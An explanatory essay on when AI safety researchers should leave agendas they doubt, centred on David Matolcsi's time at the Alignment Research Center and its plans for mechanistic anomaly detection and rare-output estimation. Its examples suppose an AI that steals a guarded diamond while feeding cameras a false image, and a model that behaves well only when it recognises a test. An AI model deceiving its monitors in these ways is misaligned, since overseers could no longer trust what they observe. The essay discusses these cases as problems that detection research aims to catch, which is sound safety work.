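# Staying on a research agenda you doubt: why it can be a costly mistake, and how to recognise the point to leave

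## Research agendas, theories of change, and one researcher who stayed too long

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work belongs to research agendas, which are sets of connected questions that people pursue over years in the hope of one larger result. Some researchers keep working on an agenda for months or years after they privately come to think it will fail. The mathematician David Matolcsi did so for 15 months at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and gave an unusually frank account of it in *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options* (2025).

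Mechanistic interpretability is a well-known research agenda. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems, into steps a person can read. A single project may concern a tiny part of one network, but the projects share the hope of eventually understanding whole networks.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which researchers expect their work to lead to the good outcome that justifies it. For example, a team that tests AI models for misalignment (aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend) expects its tests to uncover problems, the discoveries to move developers or legislators to act, and those actions to prevent harm. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's founder Paul Christiano (2026) calls such testing important but doubts one step in this chain, because developers who detect misalignment may have no good response to it.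 In that case, even tests that work perfectly could fail to prevent harm.

Large companies do some of this research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists fourteen papers and posts from Google DeepMind alone. But much of it happens in small groups that formed around one founder's idea and depend on grants from a few funders. ARC, which Christiano founded in 2021, is one such group. By July 2022 it had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. When ARC first advertised for researchers, in *ARC is hiring!* (2021), its research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. By mid-2023 Jacob Hilton had joined them, along with up to three temporary members at a time. In a group that small, a researcher who loses faith in the agenda has no other project to move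 to.

For a time, the same non-profit also housed ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. Matolcsi was on the theoretical team, then called ARC Theory and now called ARC, and had no part in ARC Evals' work. Everything below concerns the theoretical team.

### What ARC was trying to do, 2023 to 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a way to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and it wanted the method to keep working as the systems grew more capable. It planned to do this by finding explanations of how a network produces its behaviour. Interpretability researchers write such explanations for human readers, which limits how far the work can be automated. A formal proof needs no human reader, but ARC thought proof too strict a standard for neural networks. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*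 (2023) describes the team's search for a formal heuristic argument, which a machine could check but which would remain uncertain and open to correction. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. If one treats "N is prime" and "N + 2 is prime" as independent events, both hold with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². The sum of these probabilities over all N grows without limit, so one expects infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, although nobody has proved it. ARC hoped to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal language and have a computer search for explanations of a network's behaviour while the network was still in training. People would not need to understand the results. The plan required every behaviour to have an explanation, an assumption that ARC called the no-coincidence principle.

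The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes two uses for these explanations, both as steps towards ARC's larger goal. One is mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault monitored by several cameras. Throughout training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the system later steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false image, the picture looks the same but a different mechanism has produced it, and a comparison with the usual explanation should raise an alarm. The other use is low probability estimation. Testers who run a model on 10,000 inputs will probably see nothing wrong, whether it fails disastrously on one input in a million or one in a trillion. An explanation might split the disaster into conditions that have to coincide, each common enough to measure. If three independent conditions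 each turn up in 2 inputs out of 10,000, all three coincide about 8 times in a trillion. (If they are correlated, that figure may be very wrong, so a useful explanation has to capture the correlations too.) Developers could then train the model to bring the estimate down without having to find an input that triggers the disaster.

This was a long chain, and by late 2024 ARC had tested only small pieces of it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested low probability estimation on small language models. The method closest to ARC's ideas fitted a probability distribution to the scores that a model assigns to its possible next words, then extrapolated to outputs too rare to sample. It did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC pointed out that such a search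 can fail in theory, for instance when a model computes a cryptographic hash function, because nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to its input. Matolcsi calls the paper a negative result for the agenda, though he adds that first experiments are not conclusive.

ARC openly listed the subproblems it had not solved, including how to measure the quality of an explanation, how to direct the search towards potentially catastrophic behaviour, and what to do about "empirical regularities". These are features of a network that have no explanation beyond their fit to some pattern in the data. Several of the subproblems reappeared later in Matolcsi's criticism.

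### Matolcsi's fifteen months

In June 2023 ARC advertised for people with a strong theoretical background, whether or not they had worked on AI alignment before. ARC said in the advertisement that its team spent a significant part of its time considering what to work on and why, and that it wanted new members to help shape the research, so questioning the direction was part of the job. Matolcsi joined that October. By his estimate, most of his work at ARC consisted of asking Christiano and Xu versions of three basic questions, thinking about their answers, and finding that he still did not understand them.

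He was very sceptical from the beginning. He told himself to stay a little longer, since either his colleagues would convince him or he would show that the agenda did not work and free them to work on something else. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans. He kept putting these off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu.

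After about half a year, in the spring of 2024, Matolcsi no longer thought his reason for staying was sound. The same arguments kept recurring, and neither side could persuade the other. Two months later, two friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. "I should have quit then," he writes. He stayed for another seven months, largely, he says, because he feared he would find nothing else to do, and left in January 2025. He later took a job at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's rules on AI.

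Three critical posts followed on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* dates them to 30 April, 1 May and 2 May 2025. The longest is about explanations, and especially empirical regularities. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why, beyond the fact that the words occur together in its training data. Some behaviour therefore has to go unexplained. But if "Obama" can be dismissed as a pattern in the data, it is unclear what prevents someone from dismissing "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, which could leave deception undetected. In the post on anomaly detection, Matolcsi objected, among other things, that a harmless but unfamiliar event might also produce a familiar picture by an unfamiliar route, and so set off false alarms. In the post on low probability estimation, he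 could not make sense of ARC's claim that its estimates only had to be as good as what the model "knows".

ARC had supported him in writing the posts, and it then recommended them. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) directed readers to all three as a guide to ARC's large-scale plans and the objections to them. ARC had itself published a list of open problems the previous October, so the two sides agreed to a fair extent on what the obstacles were, but they disagreed about whether anyone could overcome them.

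In his note about leaving, from later in 2025, Matolcsi corrected his first post. He had written there that he was very sceptical by the time he left, but he now said this was "not quite true" because he had been very sceptical all along. He had felt intense shame while writing the posts, imagining readers asking why he had stayed if the agenda was so doomed. The correction is a reason to trust his candour, but the chronology is still his own reconstruction, and he identified the eight-month point as the moment to quit only after he had left.

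Matolcsi argues that his stay at ARC was unproductive whether or not its agenda is sound, because either the agenda is fundamentally flawed or he failed to grasp its basics after more than a year of trying. A commenter who had discussed his objections with him at length countered that if Matolcsi had misunderstood anything, it was the finer details, which have to be examined to find out whether the objections are fatal. Matolcsi replied that outsiders with no knowledge of ARC's work usually ran into the same difficulties within minutes. He also conceded that he could not tell whether he was bad at following sound arguments or whether smarter people than him had deluded themselves. This uncertainty weakens his case against ARC's agenda but has little effect on his argument that staying was unproductive.

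Matolcsi calls ARC a very good workplace, with kind colleagues who were receptive to his doubts, and says he enjoyed his time there apart from the guilt of thinking his work useless. He speaks of his own cowardice but says explicitly that he is not accusing those who remain of it. They may rate ARC's chances differently, or they may work on narrower questions, in which case he thinks it reasonable to defer to others about the agenda as a whole. He did not break with ARC, and its blog credits him as a contributor to a later piece of its research.

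The agenda has also changed since he left. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, neither ARC's 2024 map nor Matolcsi's posts reflect much of what ARC now considers central, and anomaly detection is mostly on hold. It is not yet known whether the agenda will succeed, so its outcome can't yet show whether Matolcsi's 15 months were a mistake.

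Several questions remain. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, yet he has come back to run it. How does his low estimate differ from the kind of doubt that should make a researcher leave? What harm did the last seven months do, and to whom, given that a sceptic may also help a small team? Matolcsi says he stayed partly because of motivated reasoning and largely because he feared finding nothing else to do. How far do these reasons explain why other people stay, and how much is due to shame, the time they have already spent or the way their organisations work? Could Matolcsi have recognised the point to leave when he reached it, rather than a year later?

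## Which kinds of doubt are reasons to leave

Christiano and Matolcsi both thought that ARC would probably fall short of its largest goals. Christiano came back to run the organisation anyway, while Matolcsi thinks he should have left sooner. So expecting failure is not by itself a sufficient reason for a researcher to leave.

"Doubt" can mean several things. A researcher may think her agenda will probably fail, or that it is worth less than something else she could be working on. She may not understand why her colleagues believe in it. Or she may think her own work adds nothing to it, whatever its prospects. These doubts are easy to confuse because one person can have all of them at once.

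Matolcsi, already sceptical and unable to follow his colleagues' answers, also came to think that his own work added nothing. In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he jokes that when he left, ARC could have profitably replaced him with a rock that had "Isn't this clearly impossible?" written on it. But for much of his stay, he did not think he had anything better to do. The few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety looked even less promising to him than ARC.

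### Believing an idea and working on it

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between pursuing a theory, which means working on it, and accepting it, which means treating it as true and requires evidence. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which includes stating an idea more precisely, applying it to new areas and testing it. Achinstein deliberately leaves out believing the idea, or even thinking it probable.

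The distinction helps explain how science changes. A new theory almost always has less evidence behind it than the established one. If scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, nobody would develop a new theory far enough to replace the established one.

*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) illustrates this with research on stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless investigated whether bacteria caused many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for discovering that they did. Fleisher supposes, as a simplification, that a reasonable scientist in 1980 would have given the bacterial theory a probability of about 15% and the acid theory 85%.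 Yet nearly all the research effort was going into the acid theory, which seems a poor way to divide the work.

Most scientists' neglect of the theory was therefore a reason to pursue it. Fleisher points out that it was also some evidence that the theory was false, since other scientists had presumably judged it unpromising. Marshall and Warren could also test the theory, which gave them another reason to pursue it. A test produces new evidence whichever way it comes out, so a theory that is probably wrong can still be worth testing. Physicists had an especially strong argument of this kind for the Large Hadron Collider because, according to Duerr and Fischer, they expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

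A researcher who gives her agenda a 5% chance of success should not accept that it will work, and she would mislead a funder if she said it would. She may still have good reason to pursue it if few other people are doing so and she can find out fairly soon whether it fails. She can even argue hard for it in public. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher holds that inquiry benefits from researchers who are committed to their own theories, and that this commitment, which he calls endorsement, is a different attitude from belief.

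This does not justify pursuing every improbable theory. The ulcer story is well known because the theory turned out to be right, and the 15% is Fleisher's assumption, not a figure Marshall and Warren reported. They also had a specific reason to distrust the consensus: they had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and the 1954 study had not used the silver stain that would have revealed them. Believers in a flat earth have no such reason, though they think they do. In *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons*, Fleisher says that such reasons for pursuit help explain why some people who work on improbable theories are courageous rather than reckless. The researcher in the example should therefore be able to say where her 5% comes from. If it mainly reflects politeness towards clever colleagues, it gives her little reason to stay.

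Fleisher's argument is also difficult to apply to AI safety because it is about what makes inquiry succeed, and disproving a theory counts as progress in that sense. AI safety researchers are trying to prevent harm, possibly with little time, so discovering that an agenda fails is useful to them mainly because it lets people move to something better.

### What one person's work adds

If an idea is worth pursuing, somebody should work on it, but that doesn't mean a particular researcher should. It may be a mistake for a field to have nobody working on a theory with a 15% chance of being true, but the argument for adding a hundredth researcher is much weaker than the argument for the first. A researcher deciding whether to stay therefore needs to know what would change if she left.

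Let p be the probability that the agenda succeeds if she stays, and V the value of success. If she leaves, the probability falls to some lower number, p′. The difference, Δp = p − p′, is how much her own work raises the chance of success. Staying is therefore worth Δp × V. If A is the value of her best alternative, she should leave when

A > Δp × V.

She has to estimate A the same way, by asking what would be different if she, rather than the next candidate, took the other job.

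Suppose two colleagues, Anna and Ben, both think their agenda has a 5% chance of success. Success would do 1,000 units of good, and each of them could do 2 units in another job. Anna is working out mathematics that the agenda needs and that nobody else on the team can do. Without her, the chance of success would be 4%. Her Δp is one percentage point, so staying is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. That is more than the 2 units she could do elsewhere, so she should stay.

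Ben's job is to look for flaws. In his first months he talks the team out of two bad approaches, which raises the chance of success from 4.5% to 5%. His Δp is half a percentage point, so his presence is worth 5 units and he is right to be there too. A year later he has raised every objection he can think of, and his colleagues have either answered them or decided to carry on regardless. The chance of success is still 5%, but if Ben left now it would fall only to 4.99%. Staying is now worth 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 units, a twentieth of what he could do elsewhere. Ben should leave and Anna should stay, even though they agree about the agenda's prospects.

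A low chance of success limits what anyone can contribute, because Δp can't be larger than p. If the chance were one in a million, neither Anna nor Ben could contribute more than a thousandth of a unit, and both should leave. At 5% the limit is 50 units, well above what either could contribute elsewhere, so the low probability is not by itself a reason to leave. Someone who thinks her own work adds nothing has a much more direct reason to leave, because her Δp is close to zero and almost any useful alternative is better, even if the agenda is likely to succeed.

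Nobody can measure Δp precisely. Duerr and Fischer, who take the idea of weighing the costs and benefits of research from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, say that such judgements usually can't be turned into a calculation, though Nyrup's doctoral thesis, which also starts from Peirce, does develop formal models of the choice. The formula is still useful for finding out which of a researcher's beliefs affect the decision. If Ben's doubts are all about p, he may spend months arguing over whether it is 5% or 3% when the answer would not change what he should do.

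Matolcsi initially hoped that if his colleagues did not win him over, he could disprove the agenda, which gave him a second reason to stay. The value of trying is again a product, here of how much he raised the chance that the team would discover a fatal flaw and how much good his colleagues would then do elsewhere. After half a year, by his account, neither persuasion nor disproof looked likely. His remark about the rock may be too harsh, since the Alignment Research Center later recommended his critical posts to its readers, although he wrote those posts after he had left.

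### Christiano's estimates for ARC

Christiano's figures in *Returning to ARC* show the same difference between an agenda's chance of success and what the work adds. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Achieving them would mean that ARC could find explanations for trained models' behaviour automatically and efficiently, that its methods would also work for models trained on real-world data, and that the explanations would answer questions about a model that nobody could settle by running it many times. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%.

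He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including some smaller ways in which it might help, would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He does not show how he calculated this, and he published the estimate in a post that also invites people to apply for jobs at ARC.

Christiano says success would reduce the risk by "a lot" but doesn't say how much. Suppose success would halve the risk, from 20% to 10%. If ARC had a 10% chance of success and nobody else could do the same work, ARC would reduce the risk by a tenth of those 10 points, or 1 point. Christiano's figure is 0.4 points, so on this assumption ARC's Δp would be at most 4 percentage points. That would mean someone else might well reach the same goals if ARC did not exist. If success would reduce the risk by less than half, ARC's Δp could be higher.

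One commenter on the post was "pretty confident that this will fail". Christiano himself thinks ARC will probably miss its most ambitious goals, but he considers the gamble worthwhile because so much is at stake and because he thinks very few other projects can compete with it. He also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months, which would limit the time lost.

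The 0.4 points are for the whole organisation. If ten equally useful people did the work, each would account for 0.04 points, but Anna and Ben show why an average can be misleading. Even if Christiano's estimate is right, a particular member of the team might have no good reason to be there.

A researcher could also accept his figures and still leave because she could do more useful work elsewhere. Christiano gives this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI could, in principle, keep working up to broadly superhuman systems. AI might still take over if developers apply those methods badly. He does not think developers have pushed the methods anywhere near their limits, so a researcher who is good at improving them might reduce the risk more than she could at ARC.

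### When to trust colleagues about the whole

So far the researcher has been able to judge p and V herself. On a large programme, many people can't or don't have time to, so they rely on someone else's judgement.

Suppose a mathematician is looking for a faster way to estimate how often a small network gives a certain output. She can check her estimates by running the network, so she can tell whether she is making progress without first deciding whether ARC's whole plan will work. If she trusts Christiano's judgement about the plan, with good reason, she can rely on it and concentrate on her own problem, though she still has to ask whether her work makes a difference.

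*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), an essay on relying on other people's opinions, recommends that people say openly when they are doing this. It also suggests they work out what would make them stop trusting the other person, such as a visible error in an important step of their argument, or a record of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. The mathematician could follow this advice without becoming an expert on the whole agenda.

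Deference works badly when people lose track of who has formed an independent opinion. If ten people say they believe in an agenda and eight of them are relying on the other two, a newcomer may think that ten people have examined it. She then says she believes in it too, and the next newcomer counts eleven. ARC was at some risk of this, which is called an information cascade, because Christiano and Xu did most of the big-picture thinking, according to Matolcsi.

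Deference also fails when a researcher's job is to check the judgement she would rely on. If Matolcsi had trusted Christiano and Xu about the basic questions, he would have had little left to do. But he could not reach his own judgement either, and he describes the feeling as "epistemic learned helplessness".

Learned helplessness is a psychological term for when a person or animal stops trying to escape something unpleasant because earlier attempts made no difference. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to arguments in a January 2013 essay, reposted in 2019 as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history to fit his own theories, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped changing his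 mind after reading other eccentric historians, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and decided to believe the professors.

Alexander's reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds that a claim is true, after hearing an argument for it, are

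prior odds × (probability of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ probability of a convincing argument if it is false).

Suppose a listener gives a plan a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. If its supporters have a 90% chance of sounding convincing when the plan will work and a 45% chance when it won't, a convincing argument doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. But if they have a 90% chance of sounding convincing either way, the argument is no evidence and the odds stay at 1 to 9, however impressed the listener is.

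Matolcsi's conversations with friends who knew nothing about ARC show how this could happen. In one, which he says is slightly stylised, a friend raises the problem of false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection. Matolcsi answers that tampering with cameras is fragile, because the cameras stop showing a consistent picture if some of the AI's actions are removed. The friend asks what would happen if the AI built another robot to do the tampering. Matolcsi replies that ARC would actually remove parts of the explanation, not actions, and would construct explanations that carried over to anything the AI delegated. When the friend asks what that means, Matolcsi has no answer. Christiano and Xu had answers, which sounded convincing until he went back to his room and thought them through.

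Alexander could rely on a large profession whose members check one another's work, but the people who knew ARC's plans best were those who had proposed them. Matolcsi says they were smarter than he was and better at arguing. That gave him a reason to trust them, but good arguers can also make a bad plan sound convincing. He could instead trust his first impression, which his friends shared, that the plans were impossible. That impression might have been wrong, since people often misjudge an idea when they first meet it.

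Someone who doubts an agenda can look for evidence that they can judge without following the argument. In replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that an explanation of a chess-playing AI should predict how often it beats another AI from a given position, and should take less computation than playing the games. Someone who understood none of the theory could check both. According to the same replies, ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. Evidence of this kind was scarcer when Matolcsi was at ARC, which has since made its goals more specific.

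But Matolcsi could decide whether to leave without settling whether ARC was right. He could infer little about p from his inability to understand the plans, because he could not tell whether the fault lay with him or with the plans, but he could infer much more about Δp. Alexander concedes that people who never learn this helplessness, though easier to fool, are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. ARC needed someone like that to examine its basic assumptions, and Matolcsi could no longer do it. If ARC had had a narrower mathematical problem that he could solve, he might reasonably have taken it and trusted Christiano about the rest. Without such a problem, he had good reason to leave even if Christiano was right.

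## What staying costs, and the case for staying

Matolcsi spent 15 months at ARC and thinks he should have quit after eight, which would have shortened his stay by seven months, or 47%. He also says his reason for staying no longer held after half a year. Leaving then would have shortened his stay by nine months.

These figures measure time, not harm. If a researcher does s units of good a month where she is and could do a units a month elsewhere, staying t months too long costs

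t × (a − s).

So the seven months were a loss only if Matolcsi could have done more good somewhere else. The general argument that someone in his position makes a costly mistake by staying has four premises:

1. A researcher who cannot see how the work would help contributes little to it.
2. She would contribute more elsewhere.
3. She cannot get the time back, and there may not be much of it.
4. If she keeps quiet about her doubts, colleagues, funders and newcomers get a false picture of the agenda.

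Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

### What a sceptic contributes

Researchers constantly make small decisions about what to try next, which results to check and when to give up on an approach. Someone who doesn't understand how the work would help has to guess at these decisions or ask a colleague, which takes up the colleague's time as well.

But a small team with a daring plan may need someone who keeps asking whether the plan can work. ARC seems to have benefited from Matolcsi in this way. In the discussion of his critical posts in 2025, an ARC researcher suggested to him that a general method for explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's two planned uses for it failed. Matolcsi asked for one use that did not depend on solving the problem of empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack".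 After talking with others, the researcher found only one candidate, which they did not think compelling, and conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. ARC had planned to work out how to explain networks first and deal with the regularities later, but the researcher now thought it worth working on both at once, at least to some extent.

By then, however, Matolcsi had left. He had worried about the same problem while at ARC, where he noticed that the team often put off its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities. The written exchange after he left seems to have achieved something that months of conversation had not. He could not have written the posts without first spending time at ARC, so the early part of his stay probably did help. Wu and Hilton also thank him for theoretical contributions to their 2024 paper on rare outputs. But he did not need to stay at ARC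 to be a useful critic, and his last seven months there are the hardest to justify on these grounds.

### Whether other work would be better

Matolcsi reports in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that when he finally applied for jobs, he received offers from the European AI Office and the UK government's AI Security Institute. He thought he would probably get a third from Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research. He also lists options that looked less promising than these jobs but still better than staying at ARC, including applying to become a grant-maker, creating a course on the safety research he believes in, and running simple experiments with Hungarian friends who were better at coding.

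Matolcsi later explained why he thought the experiments would be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, a leading safety researcher, had tested how well recent language models reason without writing out their steps, and two of his three studies essentially repeated well-known experiments on newer models. Matolcsi learned a lot from the results but wished that beginners had run the tests earlier. One reader replied that they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that repeated important experiments. Another warned that repeating experiments does little to help a young researcher get a job.

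Matolcsi knew much less about his alternatives in June 2024. He says he became a stronger candidate by spending his afternoons reading widely about AI safety while he was still at ARC. A job offer also shows that an employer wants someone, but not that the job does much good. One commenter doubted that the European Union could have much influence on AI, because the leading companies and most of the computing power are in the United States.

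But the value of staying is uncertain too, so uncertainty about other jobs is no reason to stay. If Matolcsi was adding almost nothing, even a mediocre job would have been an improvement. A researcher can usually find out what else she could do by applying for a few jobs, without committing to leave.

She might also hope that a failing agenda will produce something useful along the way. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance of this at ARC. He compares any such by-product to sparse autoencoders, tools for picking out concepts inside a neural network, which came out of much more ambitious interpretability research. But he considers this a poor reason to work on a plan that almost certainly won't succeed. He believes his former colleagues would agree, and would do something else if they were as pessimistic as he is.

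### Lost time and the value of waiting

Seven lost months matter more when fewer useful months remain. They are about 2% of a 30-year career, but almost 12% of the time available if safety research can make a difference only in the next five years. Some experts expect AI to match human researchers within a few years, while others don't expect it for decades.

Leaving too early can also be a mistake. If a researcher will soon know more about the agenda, she may do better to stay until then and decide with that knowledge. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it can make staying worthwhile even when she thinks the agenda will probably fail.

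Suppose Clara has 24 months of work ahead of her. She would do 2 units of good a month in another job. She gives her current agenda a 20% chance of being sound. If it is, she will do 6 units a month by staying, and if it isn't, she will do none, so staying yields 1.2 units a month on average. If she had to choose once and for all, she should leave, because she would do 48 units of good elsewhere and an expected 28.8 by staying.

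Now suppose an experiment will settle the question in three months. While she waits, she does 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 units of good on average. Then she stays if the agenda is sound and leaves if it isn't, which is worth an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 units a month, or 58.8 units over the remaining 21 months. The total is 62.4 units, 14.4 more than if she left at once.

This advantage shrinks by 1.6 units for every extra month the experiment takes, and after 12 months it is gone. If nobody is running an experiment and Clara has no other way of learning more, she loses 0.8 units for every month she waits.

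Matolcsi could reasonably expect to learn a lot in his first months at ARC, but he had much less reason to expect that after half a year of arguments that repeated themselves. Wu and Hilton's experiments, published that autumn, did not settle the question. A sceptic who joined ARC in 2026 would have a stronger case for waiting, since Christiano thinks a failure may well become apparent within a year.

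Leaving does not always rule out coming back. If Clara could take the other job now, read about the experiment when it was published, and return if it succeeded, she would do 64.8 units of good, more than if she stayed to wait for the result. Christiano himself left and came back. But a junior researcher probably can't count on being taken back as an organisation's founder can, and knowledge of unfinished research goes out of date. Matolcsi wrote soon after leaving that his memories were fading and that ARC's thinking was changing in ways he could no longer see. When Christiano answered his objections in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him but said he was now too far from the work to respond constructively.

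### What silence costs other people

Matolcsi told Christiano and Xu about his doubts, so he did not mislead the people in charge. People outside ARC knew less. Matolcsi later apologised for never finishing the public accounts he had volunteered to write, and said this was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda.

Someone considering a job at ARC in 2024 would probably have wanted to know that one of its researchers could not make sense of the basic plan after months of trying. So would a funder, who usually cannot check the mathematics and has to rely on the people doing it. If applicants and funders hear only from confident researchers, they will overestimate how much the researchers agree.

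A researcher can tell people what she thinks without resigning, and if she resigns without explaining why, they are no better informed. ARC seems to have made speaking out fairly easy, both while Matolcsi worked there and afterwards.

Even so, he began his first drafts more than a year before he published anything, and finished only after he had left. Nobody was stopping him, but as an employee he kept waiting until he understood ARC's plans well enough. After leaving, he could describe the plans as he understood them and admit that he might have got some of them wrong. Other researchers may find this easier to do while employed. Not having spoken publicly is a reason to leave only if a researcher has tried to do so while employed and found that she can't.

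### Why a field needs some stubborn people

The advice so far is for individual researchers, but if everyone followed it, people might abandon difficult ideas too soon, and the field might suffer.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his model, scientists choose between methods of solving the same problem, and each method's chance of success depends on how many of them use it. Suppose there are ten scientists and two methods. If all ten use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success. The tenth person makes little difference, so nine people would have a 59% chance. One person using the other method would have a 10% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group nine to one gives a chance of

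1 − 0.41 × 0.90 = 63.1%.

The group should therefore split between the two methods. But if each scientist picks the method that is more likely to work, all ten pick the same one and the chance of success stays at 60%.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can correct this. If a prize goes to one of the scientists using whichever method succeeds, with each equally likely to get it, each of the ten has a 6% chance of winning. A scientist who switches to the neglected method has a 10% chance. Her switch helps the group even if she cares only about the prize.

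In Kitcher's model, scientists know each method's chances of success in advance. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who have to learn those chances by experience. He too used research on stomach ulcers as his example. Each scientist in his model uses whichever method currently looks better to her, sees how well it works, and shares the result with the colleagues she is in contact with.

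A good method may be abandoned because it has an unlucky start. Suppose the usual treatment for a disease cures half of all patients and a new one would cure 60%. There is an 18% chance that at most one of the first four patients on the new treatment recovers. If every doctor hears about this and goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would show they were wrong.

Zollman found two things that protect a group from this mistake. Scientists who shared their results with fewer colleagues took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method. Strong initial opinions also helped, because stubborn scientists kept using a method after a few bad results. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they disagreed indefinitely, so stubbornness helps only if it eventually gives way to evidence. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed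 (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the better method is hard to identify.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes a related argument about AI safety. Many researchers try to influence what AI models learn in training, and many others try to stop models from doing harm if they are misaligned. He thinks the methods within each group are likely to succeed or fail together. If they fail, the field will need something different, and he considers ARC the most promising backup plan. He still thinks many people should work on the more popular methods. But if he is right that those methods tend to fail together, one more person working on them adds less protection than it seems to.

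This is a good argument for having somebody at ARC, but it doesn't show that Matolcsi should have stayed. Kitcher assumes that anyone who takes up a neglected method improves its chances, but Matolcsi doubted that he did. Zollman's stubborn scientists are useful because they keep producing new results, which repeating the same conversation doesn't do. They also believe in their work. In Zollman's model, a scientist who comes to think the other method is better switches to it, so someone with Matolcsi's doubts would already have left. A field that wants to keep an unpopular agenda alive should look for people who think it might work. A doubter can also leave one neglected project for another, as Matolcsi would have done if he had left to repeat old experiments.

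### How ARC's agenda changed after he left

When Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC's most concrete test of its ideas was Wu and Hilton's work on low probability estimation, and the results were mixed. They took three small language models and chose outputs that appeared for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found the true frequencies by running the models more than four billion times, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

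The method closest to ARC's ideas split the model's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real samples into roughly four billion artificial ones. The method did better than a simpler one based on a bell curve, but worse than importance sampling. Beating naive sampling was easy, because 65,000 runs would almost never produce outputs that rare.

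During 2025 the team chose a more specific goal. Before then, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), it had "no particular benchmark" for judging whether its methods were good enough. The new goal was to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, using the same amount of computing. If the outputs have variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, so other people can check whether a method meets this standard.

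ARC also required that the estimate not assume the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator would adjust only for the 100 known cases and put it at about 0.0001, unless it also had an explanation of why the network always produces 1. This makes sense for an AI that might behave well only when it recognises a test, even though the result looks perverse.

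ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator of this kind do at least as well as sampling. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters, and it has to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise it could just contain the answer. The conjecture is not yet fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires.

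The first large result came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and passes the results through a fixed function. The weights were random, as they are before training. The researchers estimated the network's average output without running any inputs through it. They described the values in each layer by their averages, their correlations and some further statistics that measure how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, and calculated how each layer would change these statistics.

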